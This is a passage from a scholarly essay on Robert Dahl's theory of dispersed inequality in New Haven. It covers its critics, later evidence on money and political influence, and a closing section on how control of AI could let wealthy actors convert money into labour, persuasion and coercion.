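Party politics had plenty of slack too. Connecticut introduced direct primaries in 1955, which let party members vote on contested nominations. Before the 1959 primaries, Democratic Party membership in New Haven rose from 16,500 to 22,000, but fewer than half of these members voted. Lee lost the 1951 mayor's race by two votes, so three more supporters at the polls would have made him mayor two years earlier.

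Dahl regarded slack as a protection against domination. If a group tries to take too much, the people it threatens can bring unused resources into politics. But wealthy people had the most to spare, and their restraint in the 1950s might show only that nothing had seriously threatened them. Suppose the merchant in the example uses 10 per cent of his resources instead of 2. He now brings 100 units, and the neighbourhood can match him only by using everything it has. So slack by itself favours whoever has more in reserve. It helps ordinary citizens mainly when an issue matters a great deal to them and much less to the rich.

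The reasons people stay out of politics also affect how we should judge slack. People who don't vote because the city is running well enough can be expected to return when it isn't, but those who have concluded that city hall never listens may stay away just when things get worse. Turnout figures are the same in both cases. The residents of the Hill were clearly able to organize, but they faced one developer and had a vote coming within months. Tenants facing clearance under a federal programme had much less reason to think a meeting would help, because the mayor, Yale and the Chamber of Commerce all supported the programme.

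### Holding several resources and converting one into another

Dahl claimed that different people in New Haven led in different resources, and that they could not easily use a lead in one to gain the others. Inequality stays dispersed only if the second claim is true. Lists of officeholders and notables can support the first claim, but they show little about the second, because people convert one resource into another over time.

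In the invented town, whether a lead in money brings leads in the other resources depends heavily on their price. In the version where resources are dispersed, Adams leads in money, Baker in publicity and Costa in votes. Adams has 600 of the town's 1,000 coins. He pays Baker, who owns the newspaper, 2 coins for each percentage point of publicity and buys 50 points. He then hires away Costa's campaign workers at 2 coins for each percentage point of votes they bring, and gains 45 points. He has spent 190 coins in total.

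| Person | Money before | Money after | Votes before | Votes after | Publicity before | Publicity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 60 | 41 | 10 | 55 | 5 | 55 |
| Baker | 25 | 35 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 10 |
| Costa | 10 | 19 | 60 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Doyle | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 |

Adams now leads in everything and has a majority of both votes and publicity. The order among the other three is still mixed, so inequality has become cumulative only at the top. Adams's share of the money has fallen from 60 per cent to 41, so anyone who studied money alone would think the town had become fairer. If he uses his new majority to award himself city contracts worth 190 coins, he gets back everything he spent.

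At 20 coins a point, Adams has to buy 28 points of publicity to pass Baker, which costs him 560 coins. He ends up with 33 per cent of the publicity to Baker's 32, but he has only 40 coins left and Baker has 810. He has exchanged his lead in coins for a lead in publicity, so inequality is still dispersed. With the same starting holdings, Adams can lead in all three resources in this town if each point costs 4 coins, but not if it costs 5.

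The example assumes that Baker and Costa are willing to sell, and that neither notices what Adams is doing and bids against him. Real rivals might refuse to sell at any price. Still, people who sell resources in small pieces, such as advertising space or a day's canvassing, may never consider the combined effect of all the pieces.

In New Haven, the secret ballot and ethnic loyalty made votes expensive to buy. Dahl also thought that open attempts to buy power were risky because most citizens believed in democracy, so opponents could campaign against such attempts.

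Dahl recognized that people could convert one resource into another, and he thought politicians were especially good at it. A skilled politician could start with few resources, use them to win office, and use the office to gain far more, a process Dahl called pyramiding. Lee turned popularity into office, and office into federal money and an expert staff. The results brought him business allies and more votes. By the late 1950s he had more influence across New Haven's issue-areas than anyone else, although he had begun without a fortune.

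Lee's career is good evidence against the idea that wealth controlled every route to power, but it also poses a problem for any suggestion that resources in New Haven were hard to combine. Dahl answers that Lee's position depended on elections and on allies who could desert him. He could lose most of it in a single election, whereas a patrician who lost an election still had his land, his church and his friends at Yale.

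*Does Money Buy Power* (2007), a study of lobbying in Washington, partly supports the pluralists on whether money brings success. Business and occupational groups had clearly more material resources than other kinds of group. But on any particular issue, the two sides tended to have fairly equal material resources, because poorer citizen groups often worked with richer business and professional organizations. The citizen groups contributed members and public legitimacy, which the businesses needed.

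A business that seeks out a citizen group as an ally evidently can't buy all the legitimacy it wants, which is some evidence that money can't be freely converted into other resources. However, an even split can also arise because businesses take both sides, as when banks oppose retailers. A cause that appeals to many poor people but to no wealthy organization might attract almost no lobbying. We can learn from the figures how balanced the sides were in disputes that attracted organized groups, but much less about which disputes attracted them.

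### Walzer on monopoly and dominance

The philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between monopoly and dominance, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), fits this part of Dahl's argument very well. Walzer calls a good monopolized when one person or group holds it against all rivals, and dominant when having it gives people command of a wide range of other goods. Land, for example, would be dominant in a farming kingdom where landowners automatically became judges, officers and bishops. Breaking up the great estates would end the monopoly of land, but land would still be dominant, and whoever did best in the new land market could take the same offices.

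Walzer thought that egalitarians had concentrated too much on monopoly. He would accept a good deal of inequality in money if money bought only the ordinary things that people sell to each other. Under what he called complex equality, one citizen may be richer and another may hold higher office, but neither should gain the other's advantage simply by having his own.

To limit the power of money, Walzer proposed "blocked exchanges", things that a society refuses to let people buy. His list includes votes, public offices, court verdicts and exemption from military service. In the invented town, a rule that stopped Adams from hiring away Costa's workers would leave Adams his fortune but prevent him from leading in everything. New Haven's secret ballot similarly made votes harder to buy.

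The old families Dahl described nearly monopolized several goods at once, and no group did so in the later city. He said less about dominance. His statement on page 228 that no resource dominates in most key decisions comes close to it, but a resource may be of little direct use in a decision and still be used to obtain the resource that settles it. Money doesn't count in a vote among the aldermen, for instance, but it may have helped to elect them.

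Walzer, a moral philosopher, is concerned with which exchanges a just society would block. His argument does not show that New Haven blocked them. Rules against bribery leave many legal ways to turn money into political influence. A rich man can still buy a newspaper, for example, and Jackson broke no law by owning two.

Walzer's own example of George Pullman is closer to the objections that later critics raised against Dahl. In the 1880s Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, built a town outside Chicago for his workers and owned its houses and shops. Walzer objects that owning a business had given Pullman the power to govern the people who lived there. Property alone gave him this power, without his needing to bribe a mayor or win an election, so there was no exchange for anyone to block.

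### Stone and Lindblom on power without a request

New Haven's officials needed the owners of large firms to keep investing in the city, even though it was not a company town. Two political scientists based strong objections to pluralism on this kind of dependence.

Charles Lindblom, Dahl's Yale colleague and co-author, made the argument for whole countries in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, business executives decide how many people to employ, where to put factories and which technology to use. These decisions affect the public, and voters blame the government when jobs disappear. But a government can generally only forbid a firm to do something, not order it to invest. Officials therefore have to offer inducements, and they learn to ask what business needs before anyone demands it. Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business, which it has in addition to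 lobbying and campaign money.

A company can discourage a new tax without threatening to leave. Suppose a factory pays a city $600,000 a year in property tax, and the mayor is considering a levy that would raise another $50,000 from it. If the factory stays, the city gains $50,000, but if it closes, the city loses $600,000. The levy loses money on average if the chance of closure is more than 1 in 13. The mayor also has to think about the workers, who vote. He may well drop the idea without hearing from the company, whose owners may not know he considered it.

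Clarence Stone (1980), in *Systemic Power in Community Decision Making*, developed a broader version for cities, drawing on his studies of Atlanta. He noticed that officials often favoured upper-class interests even though they needed the votes of people with much less money. He argued that officials answer to voters at elections, but to get anything done between elections they also need revenue, organizations with staff and experience, and allies whom the public respects. People in the upper strata control most of these, so an ambitious mayor favours them in the ordinary course of doing his job. Stone called this advantage "systemic power" because it comes from lasting features of society and does not require its beneficiaries to act or even to intend anything.

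Both arguments apply even where Dahl's thesis seems safest. Even if the wealthy and the officeholders are entirely different people, and the officeholders are independent, honest and popular, policy may still favour the wealthy. In that case, the wealthy do not have to use their money to gain office, because whoever wins it will have reasons to look after their investments.

Dahl noticed part of this himself. In a passage that Petras quotes, he says that New Haven's political leaders accepted the existing social and economic structure except in minor details, and assumed that the city's main economic features were "determined by forces beyond their control". Dahl saw this as a limit of local politics, but Stone or Lindblom would see it as a matter of power, since company directors controlled much of what the politicians could not.

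Redevelopment fits Stone's account better than the story of a secret elite or of a wholly independent mayor. Lee wanted to rebuild New Haven, but he needed a buyer for the land and banks that would lend, so he chose projects that Yale and the downtown firms would support. On Stone's account, Lee could have led his coalition energetically while pursuing the only kind of redevelopment that had enough funding.

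### What pluralists answer and what evidence would separate the views

Pluralists have a good reply to careless versions of this argument. Polsby pointed out that a group can benefit from a policy without having had power over it. If a new road raises the value of a warehouse, the owner may have forced the city to build the road, or may simply have been lucky. If every benefit to business counts as evidence of systemic power, and every defeat counts as a minor concession, no pattern of decisions could disprove the theory. Dahl had made the same complaint about theories of a hidden elite.

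Business also loses on issues it cares about. David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) describes how Congress passed a series of environmental and consumer laws from the mid-1960s that many large companies opposed. Business recovered much of its influence later in the 1970s, after it had organized better and the economy had weakened. Government depended on private investment throughout, so that dependence can't explain these changes by itself. Lindblom could answer that a weak economy makes officials more afraid of losing investment, which would explain the timing quite well. But he would then have to accept that the privileged position of business sometimes gives it little influence.

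A deeper disagreement is about whose influence is at work when a mayor protects a factory. Most voters want jobs. If the mayor drops a tax to save five hundred jobs, a pluralist can say that he is responding to the workers, as Dahl's theory of indirect influence predicts. Lindblom would say that the workers want the factory open only because its owners have the right to close it, and that business also does much to persuade people that no other arrangement is possible. Both descriptions can be true of the same decision, so it matters how often voters and owners want different things, and what officials do when that happens. Dahl later gave much more weight to the position of business.

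The views do make different predictions in some cases. If officials defer to owners because they fear losing investment, they should defer most to firms that can leave. United Illuminating, the electric company with the city's largest assessment, could not move its customers. Olin Mathieson, which had bought the Winchester gun company and had an assessment almost as large, could make guns elsewhere. If the city treated Olin Mathieson consistently better on taxes, zoning and services, Lindblom's explanation would gain support. If it treated them alike, or favoured whichever had lobbied harder, Dahl's would. (The comparison is imperfect, because an electric company may recover part of its taxes through higher bills and so have less reason to complain.)

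Proposals that officials drafted and then dropped would be even more revealing. A mayor's staff might abandon a tax on business because the Chamber of Commerce campaigned against it, which is the ordinary pressure that pluralists study. They might expect voters to object, which is Dahl's indirect influence. Or they might fear that a plant would close, although no businessman had spoken to them, which is what Stone and Lindblom describe. Memoranda and early budget drafts sometimes show which reason applied. Interviews with the people who prevailed usually don't, because they concern the proposals that survived.

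When an idea never reaches a draft, the best evidence comes from comparing cities. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, Matthew Crenson (1971) compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had founded and still dominated, did not pass one until 1962, although its air was filthy too. Crenson found that U.S. Steel had done very little to fight a law there. He concluded that the company's reputation for power had been enough to discourage people from raising the matter.

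A pluralist can answer that the people of Gary depended more on one employer and may have chosen steady work over clean air. Crenson's comparison can't rule this out, since two towns differ in many ways and nobody asked Gary's residents in 1949 what they would give up for clean air. It does show that a researcher can study an issue's absence from politics without assuming that someone caused it. An equivalent case in New Haven would be a tax or regulation that similar cities adopted in the 1950s but nobody there proposed.

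## Whether inequalities stayed dispersed after the 1950s

By 1971, when Crenson published his comparison of the two steel towns, Dahl had already begun to worry about the power of large companies. Over the next thirty-five years he took back some of what he had written about American democracy and called for reforms his early books gave readers little reason to want. But in the 1980s he still stood by his account of New Haven.

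### What Dahl withdrew and what he kept

Dahl's plainest retraction is in the preface that he and Lindblom added in 1976 to *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953). They wrote that they had made an "error" in treating business people as one interest group among others. Pierson's *Goodbye to Pluralism?* (2015) quotes their new view that business has a role "qualitatively different from that of any interest group", and a much more powerful one.

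The argument of the 1976 preface is hard to reconcile with page 72 of *Who Governs?*, where the Economic Notables are just one group among many. The preface is about whole countries, whose governments depend on private investment, while page 72 is about who took part in three fields of city policy. But New Haven depended on private investment too, and Dahl gave no reason why the preface's argument should not apply to cities.

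In the preface, on pages xxxi and xxxii, Dahl and Lindblom also wrote that education, status and access to organizations "tend to cluster with wealth and income", and that people can use all of these to gain influence. This is cumulative inequality by Dahl's own definition. But they did not include votes, popularity or public office in their list. The retraction undermines Dahl's claim that the economic leaders and the social leaders were different people, but not his stronger claim that neither money nor social standing brought elected office.

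*Dilemmas of Pluralist Democracy* (1982) criticized the independent organizations that pluralists had generally admired, such as firms, unions and associations. Dahl still thought that a large democracy could not do without them. But he now listed four kinds of harm they can do:

- They help to preserve inequalities, because some people have ready access to organizations and others do not.
- They encourage members to think of their narrow interests at the expense of wider ones.
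- They draw public attention to quick benefits for an organized few and away from larger, slower benefits for everyone else.
- They take over public decisions that voters and their representatives can then no longer control.

Dahl also denied that democracy requires private ownership of large firms. He acknowledged that every democratic country had a mostly private economy, but he thought that an economy of separate, socially owned firms could contain just as many independent organizations. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) he argued for worker-governed firms. He reasoned that if people who must obey a city government are entitled to elect it, employees who must obey a firm's managers have a similar claim.

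Critics disagree about how much of pluralism survived these changes. Pierson thinks Dahl and Lindblom essentially joined their opponents. Manley, who preferred a Marxist analysis of class, argues in *Neo-Pluralism* that they kept most of the old theory, including its faith in gradual change, and that this contradicted their call for major structural reform. He also thinks Dahl was wrong to treat shareholders as unimportant just because managers run the firms. Owners who never visit the factory still have a great deal of control if its managers must earn them a profit. Manley is right about shareholders, but the contradiction he sees is less clear, since someone can consistently believe that a society needs large changes and will have to make them in small steps.

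In a footnote to *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, Dahl (1984) wrote that he still believed New Haven had changed from oligarchy to pluralism over two centuries. He conceded that he had called the city a "pluralist democracy" without rigorously defining the term, and had not clearly separated the general features of pluralist systems from those peculiar to New Haven. He denied that he had written *Who Governs?* to advance a general theory of politics, and pointed out that "pluralism" is not in its index. This denial is somewhat doubtful, because in the book's opening pages, which Domhoff quotes, Dahl recommends New Haven on the ground that it "offered analogies with national politics that few other cities could provide".

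Dahl changed his mind most about what citizens ought to do. In 1956 he suggested that a large rise in political activity might endanger democracy, because the least active citizens tended to have the most authoritarian attitudes. By 1970, in *After the Revolution?*, he wanted workers to manage their firms even if output fell somewhat, and more decisions to be made in neighbourhoods and by citizens chosen by lot. Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, argues that this was a much sharper break than either Dahl or his critics admitted. If participation were only a way of getting the policies one wants, as Dahl had usually assumed, it would make little sense to give up output for more of it. Krouse concludes that either Dahl had come to value participation for its effect on the people who take part, or his new position was incoherent.

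None of this requires a different account of New Haven in 1959, since one can think that a city was pluralist and still wish that more of its people had taken part. But it does make the inactivity of most citizens look less harmless than it did in *Who Governs?*

Dahl returned to the danger of cumulative advantage in *On Political Equality* (2006), where he described two possible futures for the United States. In the hopeful one, Americans grow tired of consumption and turn to civic life. In the other, the advantages of privileged people accumulate until the majority cannot overcome them or stops trying. The second future is only a possibility, but Dahl was no longer confident that people would draw on their unused political resources to resist a group that took too much.

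Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019), a blogger's review of the book, objects that money is not the only problem. Parties form governing coalitions partly to keep other groups out, so citizens with equal votes and equal incomes would still have unequal influence on policy. That is true, but an election can put the excluded group in power, while an accumulated lead in money, education and contacts lasts much longer.

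### New Haven without its factories

New Haven's population fell from about 164,000 in 1950 to about 124,000 in 2000. Most of its large factories closed or moved away over that period, and the Winchester gun plant shut in 2006. Douglas Rae, a Yale political scientist who had been the city's chief administrative officer, traces the decline in *City* (2003). Steam power and railways had drawn factories, shops and homes close together, and many business owners lived near their plants and had good reasons to care what happened around them. Cars, trucks and the electric grid then let firms and families spread out. Rae thinks this was well underway before Lee became mayor, so redevelopment was an attempt to save a kind of city that was already disappearing.

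Outside companies bought many of the firms that remained. A Texas company took over Southern New England Telephone in 1998, and the parent of United Illuminating joined a Spanish energy group in 2015. The 1959 network that Domhoff described depended on local men who sat on one another's boards. As head offices moved to other cities, New Haven became more like Cibola, whose branch managers took little part in local affairs.

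The decline of local business weakened one possible ruling group, but it did not make resources more equal. Yale stayed and became the city's largest employer. Domhoff blames the university for part of New Haven's poverty. Yale paid low wages to thousands of its staff, and it began taking valuable downtown land off the tax rolls in the 1920s and 1930s, when manufacturing was starting to decline. It made no regular payment in place of taxes until the 1990s, when it began to give the city $2 million to $3 million a year for fire services.

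By 2004 the payment was $4.18 million, and Yale's endowment soon passed $15 billion, or about $3,600 for every dollar it gave the city. In a 2021 agreement, Yale promised about $135 million over six years, or about $22.5 million a year. Its endowment had by then reached $42 billion, about $1,900 for every dollar it would give the city annually. The city thus got more money than before, even in proportion to Yale's wealth, but it had to negotiate for it because it could not tax the university's academic buildings.

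Yale now leads New Haven in wealth, jobs, expert knowledge and prestige, which is a more cumulative set of advantages than any local company had in Dahl's time. But it still cannot vote, and its trustees mostly live elsewhere. Its opponents can also still use the local hostility that worried its officials in the 1950s, as Yale's employees showed in 2011.

That year, candidates backed by UNITE HERE, a national union that represents many Yale workers, won enough seats on the thirty-member Board of Aldermen to become the strongest force in city politics. Domhoff reports that the police chief resigned within a week of them taking control, and the city went back to neighbourhood policing. Yale agreed to pay most of the cost of New Haven Works, which trains residents for entry-level jobs at the university and other local employers. In 2015 Tyisha Walker-Myers, a union steward at Yale, became the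 board's president.

The result is good evidence that inequality in New Haven was still partly dispersed. The union's members had far less money than Yale, but they could knock on doors, and aldermanic wards are small enough for canvassing to matter. However, they also had a national organization's staff and funds, which the Hill's residents lacked when they stopped the metal houses in 1953. The benefits are harder to judge than the election result. Murders fell from 34 in 2011 to 17 in 2012, but 2011 had been an unusually bad year, and some of the fall would probably have come under any board. New Haven Works may have given residents a better chance at jobs, but Yale still decided how many jobs there would be.

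Dahl thought competition between the parties kept leaders attentive to voters, but that competition has mostly disappeared. New Haven has not had a Republican mayor since Celentano left office at the start of 1954. Candidates now compete mainly in Democratic primaries, where fewer people vote. This helps organized groups, including unions, because a few hundred reliable supporters can decide a ward.

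Dahl's expectations about Black residents proved less accurate. A columnist in The American Prospect recalls that Dahl expected them to follow roughly the same path as the Irish and Italians, with city jobs making up for the factory jobs that Black residents could not get. The columnist, who had canvassed New Haven neighbourhoods as a teenager in the late 1970s, thinks it was already clear by 1978 that racial inequalities were cumulative.

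The column notes that the city had elected only one Black mayor, John Daniels, who won in 1989. Toni Harp became the second in 2013. Black politicians had reached the highest office, as Dahl's theory predicted, but much later than the Irish and Italians. By the time Daniels took office, the factories had gone and federal renewal money had ended, so a mayor had less to offer supporters than Lee had. Petras's argument that office passed to poorer groups as it lost its value fits New Haven in 1990 better than in the 1950s.

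### Which resources go with money

Evidence from New Haven can't establish what happened in the country as a whole. Nationally, income inequality was close to its modern low when Dahl and Lindblom wrote their preface. Between the early 1970s and the time Pierson wrote, the richest 1 per cent of Americans more than doubled their share of national income, to roughly 20 per cent. But income is only one resource, and judging whether inequalities stayed dispersed requires figures that connect money with other resources.

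The link between income and political participation is one of the best studied. *Voice and Equality* (1995), by Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady, used a 1990 survey of Americans to compare people with family incomes of at least $75,000 with people below $15,000. In the richer group 86 per cent had voted, against 52 per cent in the poorer one, and 56 per cent had given money to a campaign, against 6 per cent. Richer people were also about twice as likely to have contacted an official. *The Unheavenly Chorus* (2012), by the same scholars, found that such gaps had lasted for decades, and that organized interests in Washington represented business far better than they represented the poor.

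But not every resource depended on income. *Voice and Equality* found that spare time depended mainly on whether people had jobs and young children, and hardly at all on how rich they were. People also learned to run meetings and write letters at church, where those with modest jobs had about as good a chance to practise as anyone. This kind of dispersion, which Dahl described, probably matters less in politics now that campaigns rely more on money, because one donor can give a million times as much as another, while an hour of canvassing is worth much the same whoever gives it.

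Campaign money has become much more concentrated. Pierson reports that the top 0.01 per cent gave 10 to 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40 per cent in 2012. The study he cites ranked people by how much they gave, not by how rich they were. In 2012 its top group was about 24,000 donors who had each given at least $25,000. Few people could afford to give that much, but the figure does not measure the share that came from the very richest.

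The Washington Post calculated in 2025 that the hundred wealthiest Americans had supplied about 0.25 per cent of the money in federal elections in 2000 and about 7.5 per cent in 2024. Americans for Tax Fairness, a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, reported the same year that the hundred billionaire families that gave most had provided about a sixth of the money in 2024. Its figure is higher largely because the Post counted the hundred richest people, many of whom gave little. Both counts miss donations to groups that don't have to name their donors.

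Corporations have spent about $13 on lobbying for every dollar their political committees spent on campaigns, according to calculations by Lee Drutman that Pierson cites. In 1998 business spent 22 times as much on lobbying as unions and groups such as environmentalists and consumers did, and by the early 2010s it spent 34 times as much. Over the same period, the share of lobbyists who had worked in Congress or the executive branch rose from less than 18 per cent to 44 per cent. A company that hires a lobbyist with that background is buying contacts and access that an ordinary citizen could hardly get at any price, which is a clear case of conversion.

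New Haven's business leaders had given up public office, so it is the hardest test of whether inequality has become cumulative again. In *Billionaire Politicians* (2024), Daniel Krcmaric, Stephen Nelson and Andrew Roberts found that more than 11 per cent of the world's billionaires had held or sought political office. These billionaires aimed for important posts and usually won. An ordinary citizen's chance of holding such a post is tiny, so wealth and office clearly go together at the very top. But billionaires held or sought office at a much higher rate in autocracies than in democracies, where most do not run.

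Some recent American politicians seem to combine advantages as the patricians did. Donald Trump, a billionaire who owns much of a social media company, has twice won the presidency. J. B. Pritzker, an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune, is governor of Illinois. But Michael Bloomberg spent about a billion dollars of his own money on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa. Trump was also outspent in 2016, and he had a following among voters that other billionaires could not have bought. At the national level, money is much more closely associated with participation, access and organized support than with votes. The separation Dahl found between wealth and popularity has weakened since the 1950s but has not disappeared.

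### When rich and middle-income Americans disagree

Even if the same people have money, access and organizations, officials may still decide against them. Pierson calls it a paradox that political scientists have recorded a rapid rise in inequality of resources but mostly failed to find matching inequalities of power. They have found little evidence that campaign contributions change how members of Congress vote, or that the side with more resources in a lobbying battle usually wins. Mark Smith (2000) studied issues on which American business was united and found that business was not especially likely to succeed. Such issues tend to be prominent, and elected officials pay more attention to voters when voters are watching.

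Pierson thinks researchers have looked for donors' influence in the wrong places. A final vote in Congress comes after leaders have chosen which bills to consider and committees have settled most of the details. A donor who gets a paragraph added to a tax bill may not change any votes on the bill. This is a good reason to distrust studies that look only at votes, but it doesn't show that donors actually get such paragraphs added.

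Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page avoided part of this problem in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) by comparing what people wanted with what the government did. They collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each about whether respondents favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, using the latter to represent economic elites. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups were for or against the change. They then checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

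The table gives their estimates of how strongly each set of preferences predicted adoption, first alone and then with the other two held constant. They scaled each measure from 0 to 1, so a coefficient of 0.76 means moving from the lowest support to the highest raises the estimated chance of adoption by 76 percentage points.

| Whose preferences | Considered alone | With the other two held constant |
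|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Citizens at the 90th income percentile | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that the preferences of middle-income citizens made almost no difference to policy once the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups were taken into account. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did. Even the affluent failed to get most of the changes they strongly supported, because policies are much easier to block than to pass in American government.

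Many journalists took the study as proof that the United States was an oligarchy. Its critics focused on how similar the preferences of middle-income and affluent citizens were. The correlation was 0.78, so the estimates depend heavily on the limited number of questions on which the two groups differed. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that when preferences are this similar, the test could greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens. He also stressed that the full model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

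In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien counted how often majorities of affluent and middle-income people were on opposite sides. This happened on only 185 of the 1,779 questions, or about 10 per cent. On those 185, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and middle-income people 47 per cent. Tossing a coin 185 times would produce a split at least this uneven more than four times in ten. But counting majorities also discards information, since it treats 51 per cent support the same as 90 per cent.

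Peter Enns (2015) showed how middle-income and affluent people could differ in their level of support for policies and still want much the same from government. Suppose 40, 55 and 70 per cent of middle-income people favour three proposals, and 50, 65 and 80 per cent of the affluent do. Both groups rank the proposals in the same order, so a government that followed either group would start with the same proposal. Enns found that even on questions where the groups' levels of support differed, policy ended up about where one would expect if officials had listened to the middle class and ignored the affluent.

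Gilens replied that this was only "democracy by coincidence". If officials follow the affluent, and middle-income people happen to agree with the affluent, then middle-income people get what they want without influencing policy. Polsby had used the same point to defend pluralism, arguing that a business may gain from a policy by luck. Voters may also get the policy they favour by luck.

Gilens's reply is logically sound, but it doesn't show which group officials were following. The critics have shown that middle-income Americans often got what they wanted and that the coefficient of 0.03 is too uncertain to prove they had no influence, but not that the two groups had equal influence. Poor people did worse by any of these measures, and they rarely got their way when both other groups disagreed.

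The study also provides little evidence about the very rich. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012, which a teacher and an engineer might earn together. Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright (2013) interviewed 83 much wealthier people in the Chicago area and found that their views differed more from the public's. Only 35 per cent of them thought the federal government should spend whatever is necessary to give all children really good public schools, compared with 87 per cent of the public. The sample is small and comes from one city, but it suggests that the close agreement between middle-income and affluent Americans may not extend to the people who now provide so much of the campaign money. The 1,779 questions also end in 2002, so they can't show whether the later concentration of that money gave its donors more influence.

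## How control of AI could make influence cumulative

In Dahl's New Haven, a rich man had to get much of what he lacked from people who could refuse him. A campaign worker could prefer the other candidate, and a city official could delay his request. AI could remove some of these obstacles if it comes to do these people's work.

Control of AI means the ability to decide how companies build the most capable systems, what those systems may do and who may use them. A person or company with that control might convert money into labour, expertise, persuasion, administration and even coercion, all of which have so far required many people's consent.

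| What money would buy | Whose consent it has needed | How they could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Employees | Strike or resign |
| Expertise | Lawyers, engineers, economists | Turn down the client |
| Persuasion | Canvassers, journalists, local leaders | Support the other side |
| Administration | Officials and managers | Delay, object or tell the press |
| Coercion | Soldiers and police | Disobey |

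Firms, campaigns and governments already use AI for some of this work, but nobody has shown that it can replace all the people in any row of the table.

An official who needs many people's help is restrained even when each of them is unlikely to object. Suppose he wants to do something illegal, and each person he involves has a 1 per cent chance of exposing him. If he needs ten people, he has about a 90 per cent chance of keeping the secret. If he needs a thousand, his chance is about 1 in 23,000. These figures assume that employees decide independently, but in practice fear or loyalty can keep a whole department quiet. Still, an official who could replace 990 of the thousand with obedient software would be much less likely to be exposed.

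In the invented town, Adams could buy a lead in all three resources when each point of votes or publicity cost 4 coins, but not when it cost 5. Near a threshold like this, a small fall in the price of votes or publicity can make inequality cumulative even if no one's starting holdings change.

The process can start with a resource other than money. Mayor Lee started with popularity, but he had to bargain with bankers, planners and Yale to get anything built. A mayor who could plan and administer a programme with far fewer people would have fewer allies to satisfy and fewer who could desert him.

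### Dahl's six characteristics with AI

AI would affect some of Dahl's six characteristics of dispersed inequality much more than others:

1. Citizens have many kinds of resources. AI adds another, access to capable systems. But if employers and armies stop needing people, the threat to withhold work or military service will lose its value.
2. Citizens hold nearly all of these resources unequally. This would remain true, though AI might make expertise less unequal. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot to explain an eviction notice, while the landlord probably had a lawyer already.
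3. People who are best off in one resource are often badly off in others. AI threatens this most directly, because rich people could buy substitutes for the skill and staff they lack. They could even buy something like time. Verba, Schlozman and Brady found that spare time hardly depended on income, but a donor who pays for a million AI conversations gets the equivalent of a great many volunteers' evenings.
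4. No single resource dominates most key decisions. AI would weaken this if nobody could do well in business, elections or government without the best systems. Access to those systems would then be what Walzer called a dominant good.
5. A resource that works in one issue-area often fails in another. A banker's authority in New Haven mostly stopped at finance, but a single AI system can help with a bond issue, a zoning appeal and a reading curriculum. It cannot make parents think that the banker has any business deciding how their children learn to read, so AI would weaken this characteristic only in part.
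6. Hardly anyone lacks resources altogether. AI might strengthen this for a while by helping people with little money or schooling to organize and to understand official rules. Later, if their work lost its value, many people might have little left except the vote.

The benefits to ordinary citizens in this list come mostly from using AI rather than controlling it, and citizens can lose access to AI more easily than they can lose their votes. A tenants' association might become much more effective with a good AI system, but the company that supplies the system could raise the price, change what it will help with, or close the account.

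### States and employers that no longer need people

People have some influence simply because others need their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from the influence people use deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. Payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms therefore have to offer wages that people will accept and sell things that people want. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and what consumers wanted would matter less to firms.

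Governments also need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and they rely on most people to obey the law voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence did much to make states more inclusive and responsive. As a warning, they point to the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income. Its rulers can use the money to keep the army and the social elite loyal, and have less reason to listen to everyone else.

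The source of a government's revenue affects how much a general strike costs it. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's work and 20 per cent from AI companies. A strike that halves the amount of work costs it 40 per cent of its revenue. If the shares are reversed, the same strike costs it 10 per cent.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies that replace workers would grow richer and could spend some of the gains on lobbying and publicity, which could win them rules that favour further automation. Redistribution would support people financially but might not restore their influence. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their work.

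Drago and Laine (2025) also compare AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse*. In the introduction, they write that automating all work would remove the economy's need for regular people. Powerful institutions would then gain little by investing in them. Laws and good institutions might not last once people had lost their economic leverage, so Drago and Laine want developers to spread tools that keep people economically useful.

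Drago and Laine mainly worry that AI will entrench people and institutions that are already powerful. This would be cumulative inequality in Dahl's sense, because the owners of AI would gain wealth and political influence together. Kulveit and colleagues take that possibility seriously but also think humans in general could lose influence to AI systems.

In New Haven, work has supported political influence. The union that won control of the Board of Aldermen in 2011 had members and dues because Yale needed clerks, technicians, cooks and cleaners. If Yale could replace most of them, the union would lose much of its income and its ability to threaten a strike. The former employees could still vote and canvass, but they would need another way to fund their organization.

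Pensioners are the best counterexample to this argument. Most of them do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies treat their pensions with great care, largely because so many pensioners vote. This suggests that a group can keep its influence long after employers have stopped needing it. However, workers who expect to retire, and officials and soldiers with elderly parents, also have reasons to protect pensions. No democracy has yet had to rely on votes alone to protect a population whose work nobody needed.

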